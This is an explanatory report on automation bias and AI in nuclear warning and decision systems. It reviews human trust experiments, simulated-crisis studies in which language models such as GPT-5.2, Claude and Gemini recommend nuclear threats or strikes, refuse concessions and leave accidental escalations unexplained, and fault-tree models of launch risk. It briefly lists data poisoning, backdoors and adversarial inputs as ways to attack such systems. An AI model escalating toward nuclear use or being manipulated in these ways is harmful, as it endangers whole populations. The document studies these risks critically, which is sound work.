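Suppose a machine is wrong 1% of the time and its operator misses one in five of its errors. The combined error rate is 0.2%. If an upgrade halves the machine's error rate to 0.5%, but the operator becomes so trusting that he misses three errors in five, the combined rate rises to 0.3%. An upgrade lowers the combined rate only if it cuts the machine's error rate by a larger factor than it raises the operator's miss rate.

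People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Both too much trust and too little have led to deaths. In 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries, relying partly on faulty automatic identification, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although by one account the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

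*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI. But the rates include changes made after good advice as well as bad, and few participants had a strong background in AI, so the 16% figure is uncertain.

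The best recent evidence about military users comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

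| Response to the AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds in which the AI disagreed with them | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an estimated share of rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all rounds in which the AI disagreed with them | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the machine's advice. But judging from the figures, only about half of the contradictory advice was correct, which means the cadets rejected more than 80% of the correct advice they received. They may have followed less bad advice simply because they ignored nearly all advice.

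Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, though they accept that their design cannot prove it. The cadets started out better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the public. They were also mostly men and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, sex and knowledge of AI, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military academy.

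Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the system's label described it as extensively tested. The researchers count this as a sign of good judgement, but they had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the label was no guide to the advice's accuracy. Testing justifies trust only if the tests resemble the real task, and nobody can show that they do for software that has to recognise a nuclear attack.

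### What a human in the loop can and cannot do

A human in the loop is someone who must approve an action before a machine can carry it out. This makes that person responsible for the decision and gives them a chance to refuse, but it does not guarantee that they have time to think, evidence from another source or any inclination to disagree.

The experiments probably show human oversight at its best. Participants made their own judgement before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a warning officer who sees the software's assessment first has no earlier judgement to defend. The study also did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A person whose only job is to approve recommendations cannot catch an attack or a fault that the software does not report.

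An organisation can also weaken human oversight through its rules. If a commander's procedures require staff to trust the software unless they can prove it wrong, an officer who follows a bad recommendation is obeying orders rather than showing automation bias. Speed has a similar effect. In the American war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used an AI targeting system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to check more carefully or to choose more targets.

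By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI under which states should train personnel to understand such systems and reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and training that only explains the danger of automation bias may achieve little.

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Some of the best evidence is for planted test cases. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the real trials. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials that revealed the correct answer after each response. For about half the students, these trials were scattered through the task and all contained a T. For the others, they were grouped in the middle and half contained a T. False alarms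 stayed below about 2%. Airports in many countries already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students had to look for two different letters, they improved mainly at finding the one researchers planted more often. Planting copies of past faults would therefore do little to help an officer notice a new kind of fault.

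Putting fake attacks into a live warning system is also dangerous. This happened by accident at NORAD in November 1979. An airport can reveal the fake as soon as the screener responds, before anyone opens the bag, but a fake attack could reach other command centres before anyone revealed it. Planted faults would be safer on a separate training system, or in equipment checks that cannot trigger a nuclear alert, though crews might behave differently if they knew they were being tested.

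The evidence for adding a second person is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the number of missed rare targets and another in which it did not. In the study that found no reduction, the two people worked together, so each may have relied on the other. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two readers. A second officer is most likely to help if he judges the raw data before learning what the software or the first officer concluded, because two officers who read the same screen can make the same mistake.

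People may check a system more carefully if they have seen it fail than if they have only been told that it can. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 volunteers to run a simulated industrial process using software that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's recommendations more thoroughly. Some participants still followed bad advice, and the sample was very small. Nobody has published a similar trial with nuclear warning officers, although it would need only a simulator and a record of which data they checked before accepting the software's advice.

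## What language models recommend in nuclear crises

A language model is software that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Warning software can classify a signal, but a language model can also summarise intelligence, draft a president's options and write a case for one of them. Seven nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control nuclear decisions, but a leader who keeps that control could still read a briefing that a model helped to write.

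This could matter because the earlier experiments showed that the list of options people see affects what they choose. Officers who asked a model to draft the list would give it some of that influence, and automation bias might stop them from noticing what it had left out. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, predicts that specialised models will do separate tasks, such as mapping how a conflict might escalate, instead of a single model acting as strategist. This is already happening outside nuclear command. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that most parts of the US military use Anthropic's model Claude every day alongside the Maven targeting system.

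Language models have almost no real nuclear decisions to learn from. They learn from what people have written, including histories of 1945 and 1962, books on strategy, memoirs and novels. Developers then adjust the models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more common. The raters also have no record of good and bad nuclear decisions to guide their ratings.

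Two groups published early experiments in 2024. Rivera and colleagues, in work summarised by Stanford's AI policy institute, HAI, simulated conflicts among eight invented nations. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Both groups found signs that models could be aggressive. Three studies from 2026 used newer models and gave them the option to use nuclear weapons.

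### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They chose from a ladder of 30 options adapted from the work of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist. Eight options were concessions, one restored the positions held before the crisis, eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. The nuclear options ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were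 under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities.

Territory then shifted towards the side that chose the higher step, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the model chose. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. Each model appears 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

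| Model | Nuclear signal or higher | "Tactical use" or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on three events. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents escalated the lesser nuclear actions it had chosen. Claude never reached it in 14 appearances, but that is weak evidence of a firm limit. By the method used earlier for 81 years without nuclear war, this record is compatible with a rate of up to about 19%.

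No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose, returning to the positions before the crisis, made up about 7% of choices. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's choices most. Nine games had no time limit except a 40-turn maximum, and the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the "tactical use" level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the deadline made no difference and the appearances were independent, a split that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

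However, the deadline games used different stories, some of them far more threatening. In one, players read that the enemy was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that their government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Unlike a real missile warning, his deadlines also did not give the models less time to think. A losing side could not recover after the deadline, so its position was closer to that of a president who believes that missiles must be launched now or lost.

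Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. This fits the model's written reasons, in which it described even its late strikes as meant to avoid population centres. Payne cannot test the idea because he has no access to OpenAI's training methods.

The models did not always take alarming reports at face value. In one game, intelligence reported an imminent nuclear attack. Claude wrote in its reasoning that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on it could start the war if it was wrong. Its first move was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

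### What the 95% counts

The most widely quoted result from Payne's study is that something nuclear happened in 95% of the games. He uses the figure for two different counts, each of which amounts to 20 games out of 21:

- **Threats by both sides.** In 95% of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side did so in every game.
- **"Tactical use" by at least one side.** In 95% of games, at least one side reached the step for a single battlefield nuclear strike, or went higher.

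The number of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower than the 20 in the second count. Two of the higher steps are threats against cities rather than strikes, so a model that jumped straight to such a threat would count as having used a weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats made without the full effects of nuclear war. Neither count refers to all-out war.

Press accounts have confused nuclear signalling with nuclear use. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* describes a detonation in 20 of 21 matches. Computer Weekly first reports nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then uses the same figure for signalling. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie,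 2026) says at least one side signalled in 95% of games, but the correct figure is 100%. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% and does not explain the difference.

A second figure has the same problem. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in Payne's paper that rate covers all nuclear-level actions, including signals. He gives the rate for tactical use as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

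Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game*, published by King's College London, has added to the confusion by calling nuclear use "near-universal". The term fairly describes his second count, as long as readers remember that "use" nearly always meant use on the battlefield.

### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models separate multiple-choice questions instead of having them play a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The rest were about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from building them.

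The team made 9,514 prompts from the scenarios by varying which real country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, although both are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, at 1.9%, but also most often advised no escalation at all, at 58%.

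Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A buyer who tested a model only on crises would not learn how it advises on other subjects.

The models' answers often varied between runs of the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, some runs recommended a nuclear option and others did not. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the researchers also shuffled the order of the options on every run. Developers can reduce the randomness in word choice so that a model repeats its most likely answer, but that answer is not necessarily better advice.

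Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it is given a particular prompt. An officer who submits the prompt five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and an adviser who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one. If the briefing shows only the last answer, the president cannot know that the earlier ones were different.

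The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. The average rate of recommending nuclear threats or use was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be appropriate, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers the researchers read, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

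But the same tendency could mislead an American officer who asked a model what North Korea was likely to do. If the model overestimated the chance of a nuclear threat, the officer might assume too high a base rate and find the next alarm too convincing.

The added sentences had smaller effects. Saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

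### The same decision in Japanese

All the prompts in the benchmark were in English. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects the models' advice. Nine models advised an invented country, Alpha, on the last move of a board game. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival, Beta, did not. A launch would eliminate Beta and win the game, with no possible retaliation. The prompt included nothing about civilians or morality.

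Touchent used three versions of the game. In the first, Alpha would lose without a launch. In the second, the scores were tied. In the third, Alpha was winning easily, so a launch was unnecessary. Each model played each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often four of the models launched, with the English rate first and the Japanese rate second.

| Model | Losing | Tied | Winning easily |
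|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

To find out why, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the third version again and told it which language to reason in. The language of the reasoning affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. With an English prompt, Claude launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%.

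Moral duty and civilian deaths came up much more often in the Japanese reasoning. Among the English answers, Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 cases where it used moral words in its reasoning, and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This does not prove that the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produced the reasons and the choice together.

Touchent suspects that Japanese texts link nuclear weapons more closely to their victims. Japanese Wikipedia, for example, has articles on pianos and streetcars that survived the atomic bombings. But Touchent could not inspect the training data, and the word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 written explanations.

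Claude Opus translated the prompts, so some of the effect could come from the wording of the translations. Translation cannot explain the result when the prompt was in English and the reasoning was in Japanese, because that prompt was otherwise identical to the standard English one.

Prompting in Japanese is not a reliable safeguard. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Other languages sometimes made a launch more likely. When Alpha was winning easily, for example, Gemini Pro's launch rate rose from 53% in English to 100% in French and Portuguese.

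The instruction to reason in English also raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. An engineer could add such an instruction to a military system for convenience without realizing that it had changed the system's advice.

### Why the results differ so much

Newer models do not explain the gap between these studies, because GPT-5.2 took part in all three:

| Study | Task | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
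|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Repeated turns against an opponent | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Repeated turns against an opponent | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | Last move of a game, no retaliation possible | 93% to 100% of runs |

The Payne rows use his "tactical use" level, with its drawbacks. Part of the difference arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which a model reached a given level at least once. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). With an 8% chance per decision of a nuclear threat or use, the lowest rate in the benchmark, 92% of games would include at least one.

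Compounding could therefore explain most of the gap in threats, but only about half of the nuclear use that Payne reported. His games also had an opponent that could respond, so one side's escalation gave the other a reason to escalate. A benchmark question, by contrast, ended with the model's first answer.

The scoring probably matters just as much. In Payne's game, a side that chose a lower step than its opponent lost territory. Threats against cities gained much less territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. The models could not see the value of each step, but they could see who gained territory after each turn. The loss of territory is a simpler explanation for why they did not make concessions than the ones Payne suggests, which are their training or an excessive concern for reputation.

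The rules also penalized disaster too lightly. If disaster is no worse than conceding, the highest acceptable risk in the earlier crisis formula is 100%. Nuclear strikes in Payne's game destroyed military forces, but the score did not count dead civilians. Touchent's game had no retaliation, and its prompt included a statement that the models' leaders expected them to win.

The benchmark had no score, so its models had less reason to escalate. But it left out many options a real adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When a sample of prompts included "none of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The benchmark may therefore overstate how readily models would recommend force if they could write their own advice.

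### How much the simulations can tell planners

The models may have treated the scenarios as fiction. Touchent used a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, would not answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. The possibility that they were treating it as fiction makes the launch rates poor evidence of what the models would advise in a real war. The models could still be unsafe, because military staff spend much of their time on exercises and war games, and a model may have no reliable way to distinguish an exercise from a crisis.

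None of the three studies had people perform the same task, so the studies cannot show that models are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons. Many people playing Touchent's board game would probably launch too. American officials in Cold War games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but those games had different rules and no automatic reward for escalating.

Most of the questions also have no correct answer. A nuclear threat might prevent a war or start one, so if a model recommends threats in 23% of its answers, that figure is not its error rate. Inconsistency is easier to criticise. If a model given the same facts recommends a nuclear threat in one run and no escalation in the next, at least one answer is poor advice unless the two options are about equally good. If they are, the advice should include that fact.

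The exact rates will not stay useful for long. Payne published his results for Claude Sonnet 4 in February 2026, and Touchent was testing Sonnet 4.6 by 1 March. A military version with its own instructions and documents could behave differently from either. Jensen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the complete system an organisation plans to use, not just the model.

Payne sees the simulations as a way to study crises that have rarely happened. Models can play thousands of games at little cost, and planners can change one condition at a time. He does not propose that models make nuclear decisions, and he says their results need to be calibrated against human reasoning before anyone relies on them.

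Planners have good reason to use models to find possible routes to war. In several of Payne's games, opponents predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 based on its earlier behavior, but it escalated near the deadline. Human planners could ask whether a real enemy might misjudge them in the same way, without treating the simulation as a measure of how likely that is. Bennett and Scouras defend lists of possible paths to nuclear use on similar grounds. Disagreement between runs helps here, because a planner looking for overlooked dangers wants a variety of answers.

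This is a much weaker case for using the percentages. Planners would need to change the scoring, for example by making any nuclear strike a heavy loss for both sides and rewarding a settlement, and see whether a route still appeared before treating it as more than an artefact of the game. They would also need to have people play the game under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues propose a simpler first step of giving their scenarios to human experts and measuring how often the experts agree.

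## Modelling the risk of AI in nuclear command

No country has ever launched a nuclear weapon on a false alarm, so nobody can count past cases to see whether AI would make such a launch more likely. Probabilistic risk assessment, the method Hellman recommends, handles such cases with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a disaster into the failures that must combine to cause it and assigns each a probability. A fault tree shows how a change in one part of a warning system affects the overall risk, though it can't supply the missing data.

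### A fault tree for launch on a false alarm

Suppose the disaster is a leader ordering a nuclear launch because of a false alarm. For this to happen, the sensors must raise a serious false alarm, a second sensor must fail to refute it, officers must accept it and the leader must order a launch. All four are necessary, so their values multiply:

yearly risk = false alarms a year × P(second sensor fails to refute) × P(officers accept) × P(leader orders launch).

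Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. If, for illustration, there is one serious false alarm a year and the three probabilities are 1%, 10% and 10%, the risk is

1 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

When any one of several failures would be enough to cause an event, their rates are added instead. The rate of false alarms, for example, is the sum of the rates for faulty chips, misplaced test data, sunlight on clouds and every other cause, including causes nobody has thought of.

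Now suppose the military installs AI that cuts serious false alarms tenfold. The same model interprets the data from both sensors, so a mistake about one is often repeated with the other, and the chance that the second sensor fails to refute a false alarm rises from 1% to 10%. Automation bias raises the chance that officers accept a false alarm from 10% to 50%. The risk is now

0.1 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year.

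That is five times the original risk, even though the software cut false alarms exactly as its buyers hoped.

The change in the second sensor is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards thought to be independent. A few shared mistakes are enough to cause a change this large. If the model misreads both sensors in one false alarm out of eleven, and the radar still rules out 99% of the others, the second sensor will miss about 10% of false alarms (1/11 + 10/11 × 0.01). Adding a third sensor that fed the same model would only lower the chance that both checks fail to about 9%. If the third sensor instead had separate software and the original radar's 1% failure rate, that chance would fall to 0.1%.

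Common-cause failures can happen without AI. In November 1979, four command centres showed the same false attack because they all received it from NORAD. Data-fusion software can create the same problem if officers can no longer see the separate sources.

### When AI lowers the risk

The table varies the inputs and keeps the chance that the leader orders a launch at 10%.

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Second sensor fails to refute | Officers accept | Yearly risk |
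|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI, shared model, more trust | 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI, shared model, same trust | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI, separate sensors, more trust | 0.1 | 1% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI, separate sensors, same trust | 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI that only helps officers spot contradictions | 1 | 1% | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |

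A shared model and more trusting officers together multiply the other terms by 10 × 5 = 50, so AI would have to cut false alarms more than fiftyfold to lower the risk.

Keeping the second sensor independent matters more here than preventing automation bias. If officers accepted every false alarm that reached them, the risk would only return to 1 in 10,000 with an independent sensor, but would rise to 1 in 1,000 with a shared model.

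The leader may also become more trusting. If this raised the leader's chance of ordering a launch on a false alarm from 10% to 50%, the shared-model arrangement would carry a risk of 1 in 400 a year, 25 times the risk without AI.

These comparisons are more useful than the values themselves. If all four inputs for the system without AI were too low by a factor of three, its true risk would be about 1 in 120 a year, and if they were too high by the same factor, it would be 1 in 810,000. The historical record is too short to show which figure is closer to the truth.

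### What the fault tree leaves out

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier failures have already happened, and such probabilities are hard to estimate. Officers might accept 10% of false alarms in simulations but 60% of those that a second sensor has failed to refute, which are much more convincing. The 60% figure belongs in the fault tree, because the officers there see only alarms that have passed this check. If a leader who heard their confident briefing would order a launch 30% of the time, the risk without AI would be about 1 in 560 a year, 18 times the first estimate.

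A crisis raises every term at once. Suppose a severe crisis takes up 2% of the time, and that during it false alarms come at a rate of three a year, the second sensor fails 3% of the time, and officers and the leader each go along with a false alarm half the time. The risk during the crisis is then 3 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.25% a year. Averaged over calm and crisis, the yearly risk is

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.0225 ≈ 0.00055, or about 1 in 1,800.

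More than 80% of the risk comes from 2% of the time. Averaging each input over calm and crisis before multiplying would give a risk of about 1 in 7,900, less than a quarter of the correct figure, because the inputs are all high at the same moments.

Fault trees also work best for parts that fail by chance, such as the pumps in a reactor, but an enemy can attack two safeguards together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists ways to attack AI systems, including poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in the code and inputs designed to fool the model. An attacker who found an input that fooled both sensors would raise the 10% in the shared-model tree to 100%. Shanahan expects opponents to aim disinformation at leaders and analysts too.

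The tree counts only false alarms, so a system that never raised an alarm would have a perfect score. But that system would also miss a real attack, which would break the "always" half of the always/never rule. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push states to automate more.

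Deliberate nuclear use is missing from the model, and AI may affect it more. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch, but that AI makes a war started by humans more likely, for example through arms racing and miscalculation. A state that fears AI could find its missile submarines and mobile launchers has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Su and colleagues add that such a state might adopt launch on warning to protect its ability to retaliate. Its risk of launching on a false alarm would then rise from almost nothing to the level estimated by its own fault tree, even if its warning system used no AI.

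Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, thinks the largest risks may come less from giving AI authority over weapons than from the way it speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. A fault tree could include these effects only by raising the values of its human terms, and nobody knows by how much.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

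Testing could replace some of these guesses with measurements, but only for fairly common failures. By the rule of three, it takes about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million tests. Retraining the model to fix that failure produces a new model, and the old tests are only indirect evidence about it.

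A computer can run three million tests, but it is harder to make them resemble real use. Three million slightly altered copies of 1,000 recordings are closer to 1,000 tests than to three million, because a model that handles one copy correctly will probably handle the others. Suppose also that 1% of real alarms have causes absent from the test data, and that the software gets half of those wrong. Its real failure rate would be at least 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the one-in-a-million rate that the tests appeared to prove. According to Su and colleagues, a common concern is that the shortage of past crises makes AI hard to train. The same shortage makes it hard to test.

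The best argument for a fault tree is that it breaks the risk into steps that are easier to test. Nobody could observe a complete warning system for millions of years, but researchers can measure how often officers accept false alarms in a simulator. If nobody accepted one in about 300 trials, researchers could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% under those conditions. The Federation of American Scientists wants such trials to match real deployment as closely as possible, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

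The last step can't be tested this way. Only 14 people have been president of the United States since Hiroshima. Even if all of them had gone through a realistic simulation of a false alarm and refused to launch, the 95% upper bound on the launch rate would be about 19%, and that assumes the next president would behave like the others.

### Proposals for limits and thresholds

Several analysts want states to promise more than human control. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), a brief for the European Leadership Network, proposes thresholds for where and how states may use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard risk assessment for American systems.

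| Proposal | Who would set it | Limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltini and Pan | The US and China, then other nuclear powers | An agreed probability, such as 1 in 10 million a year | Not specified |
| Saltini | The nuclear powers, drawing on research the EU could commission | No AI failure may lead to catastrophe | Not specified |
| Federation of American Scientists | Pentagon offices, STRATCOM and the agency that looks after US warheads | None; tests for false output, operators' trust and security | The Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM |

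Saltini and Pan take their model from civil nuclear power. American regulators used to require backup safety features without estimating how likely any particular accident was. They began to use probabilities after a 1975 study calculated the risks of reactor accidents, and especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The Commission explains this approach with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but who may use either a rip-cord or an automatic device to open it.

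To apply the idea to AI, Saltini and Pan start with a fault, such as software that generates false data about a threat, and trace the possible consequences in an event tree. Backup systems might correct the data, or operators might check it against the original source. If both fail, the false data influences a strike recommendation. Analysts would multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results for all starting faults. If the total exceeded the limit, the state would have to remove some of the AI or strengthen the safeguards.

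The fault tree supports their main complaint about "human in the loop" promises. People make the last two decisions in every row of the earlier table, yet the risk varies from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100,000. A state could therefore keep its promise and still face a risk near 1 in 2,000.

Their suggested limit of 1 in 10 million is very demanding. The illustrative system without AI exceeds it a thousandfold and, if nothing else changed, could meet it only by having a serious false alarm less than once in 1,000 years. Yet the limit would be loose by some standards. If nine states each just met it, the total risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year, some 90 times the risk that Hellman said he would accept.

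The comparison with reactors is weaker on evidence and inspection. Reactor operators have thousands of reactor-years of experience and long records of how often pumps and valves fail. They also answer to a regulator that can visit the plant and shut it down. A nuclear command system is secret, each country has only one, and no outside inspector can see how it works.

Saltini and Pan argue that detailed rules about AI would be very difficult to verify because software is intangible. A numerical limit would be no easier to verify, because a rival government would have to trust a calculation based on secret sensor data and launch procedures, and the country making the calculation would choose the inputs. Saltini and Pan also note that states that feel at a disadvantage may accept more risk for faster decisions, so the states with the most dangerous systems may be the least willing to agree to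 a strict limit.

An honest calculation might not be reassuring either. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm a year and four safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the annual risk that all four fail is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million, well within the limit. But if one false alarm in 10,000 has a cause that defeats all four safeguards, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, a thousand times over the limit. Whether the state complies depends almost entirely on the rate of these common-cause failures, which it is least able to measure.

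Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They would keep layers of backup safeguards regardless of the results, but they still think the effort would be worthwhile because it would expose how little the promise of human control achieves. That is plausible if the results become public, but a government with an alarming or very uncertain result would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

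A relative limit would be easier to apply. Saltini and Pan's broader goal is that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and analysts can partly judge whether it does without knowing the total risk. When they compare two versions of the fault tree, every term that AI leaves unchanged cancels out. They need to know whether the software makes a president more likely to launch on a false alarm, but not how likely such a launch already is. However, using this standard means accepting the existing risk.

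Saltini's 2025 brief bases the thresholds on the properties of the model, the job it does and the amount of human control and backup around it, but gives no number. Her principle is that an AI failure must never have catastrophic consequences. Read literally, this would rule out almost any use in warning or planning, because some chain of events could always connect a mistake to a disaster. A more workable reading is that the rest of the system must stay safe even when the AI gives the worst possible answer. Engineers can test this by feeding false output into a separate training system and seeing what catches it.

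The memo from the Federation of American Scientists is the most practical of the three because existing American agencies could start the tests without waiting for a treaty. But it sets no pass mark, so a project could perform badly and still go ahead. STRATCOM, which would use the software, would also help write the assessment and carry it out. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits, which would reduce this conflict of interest. It also recommends that military officials in nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations.

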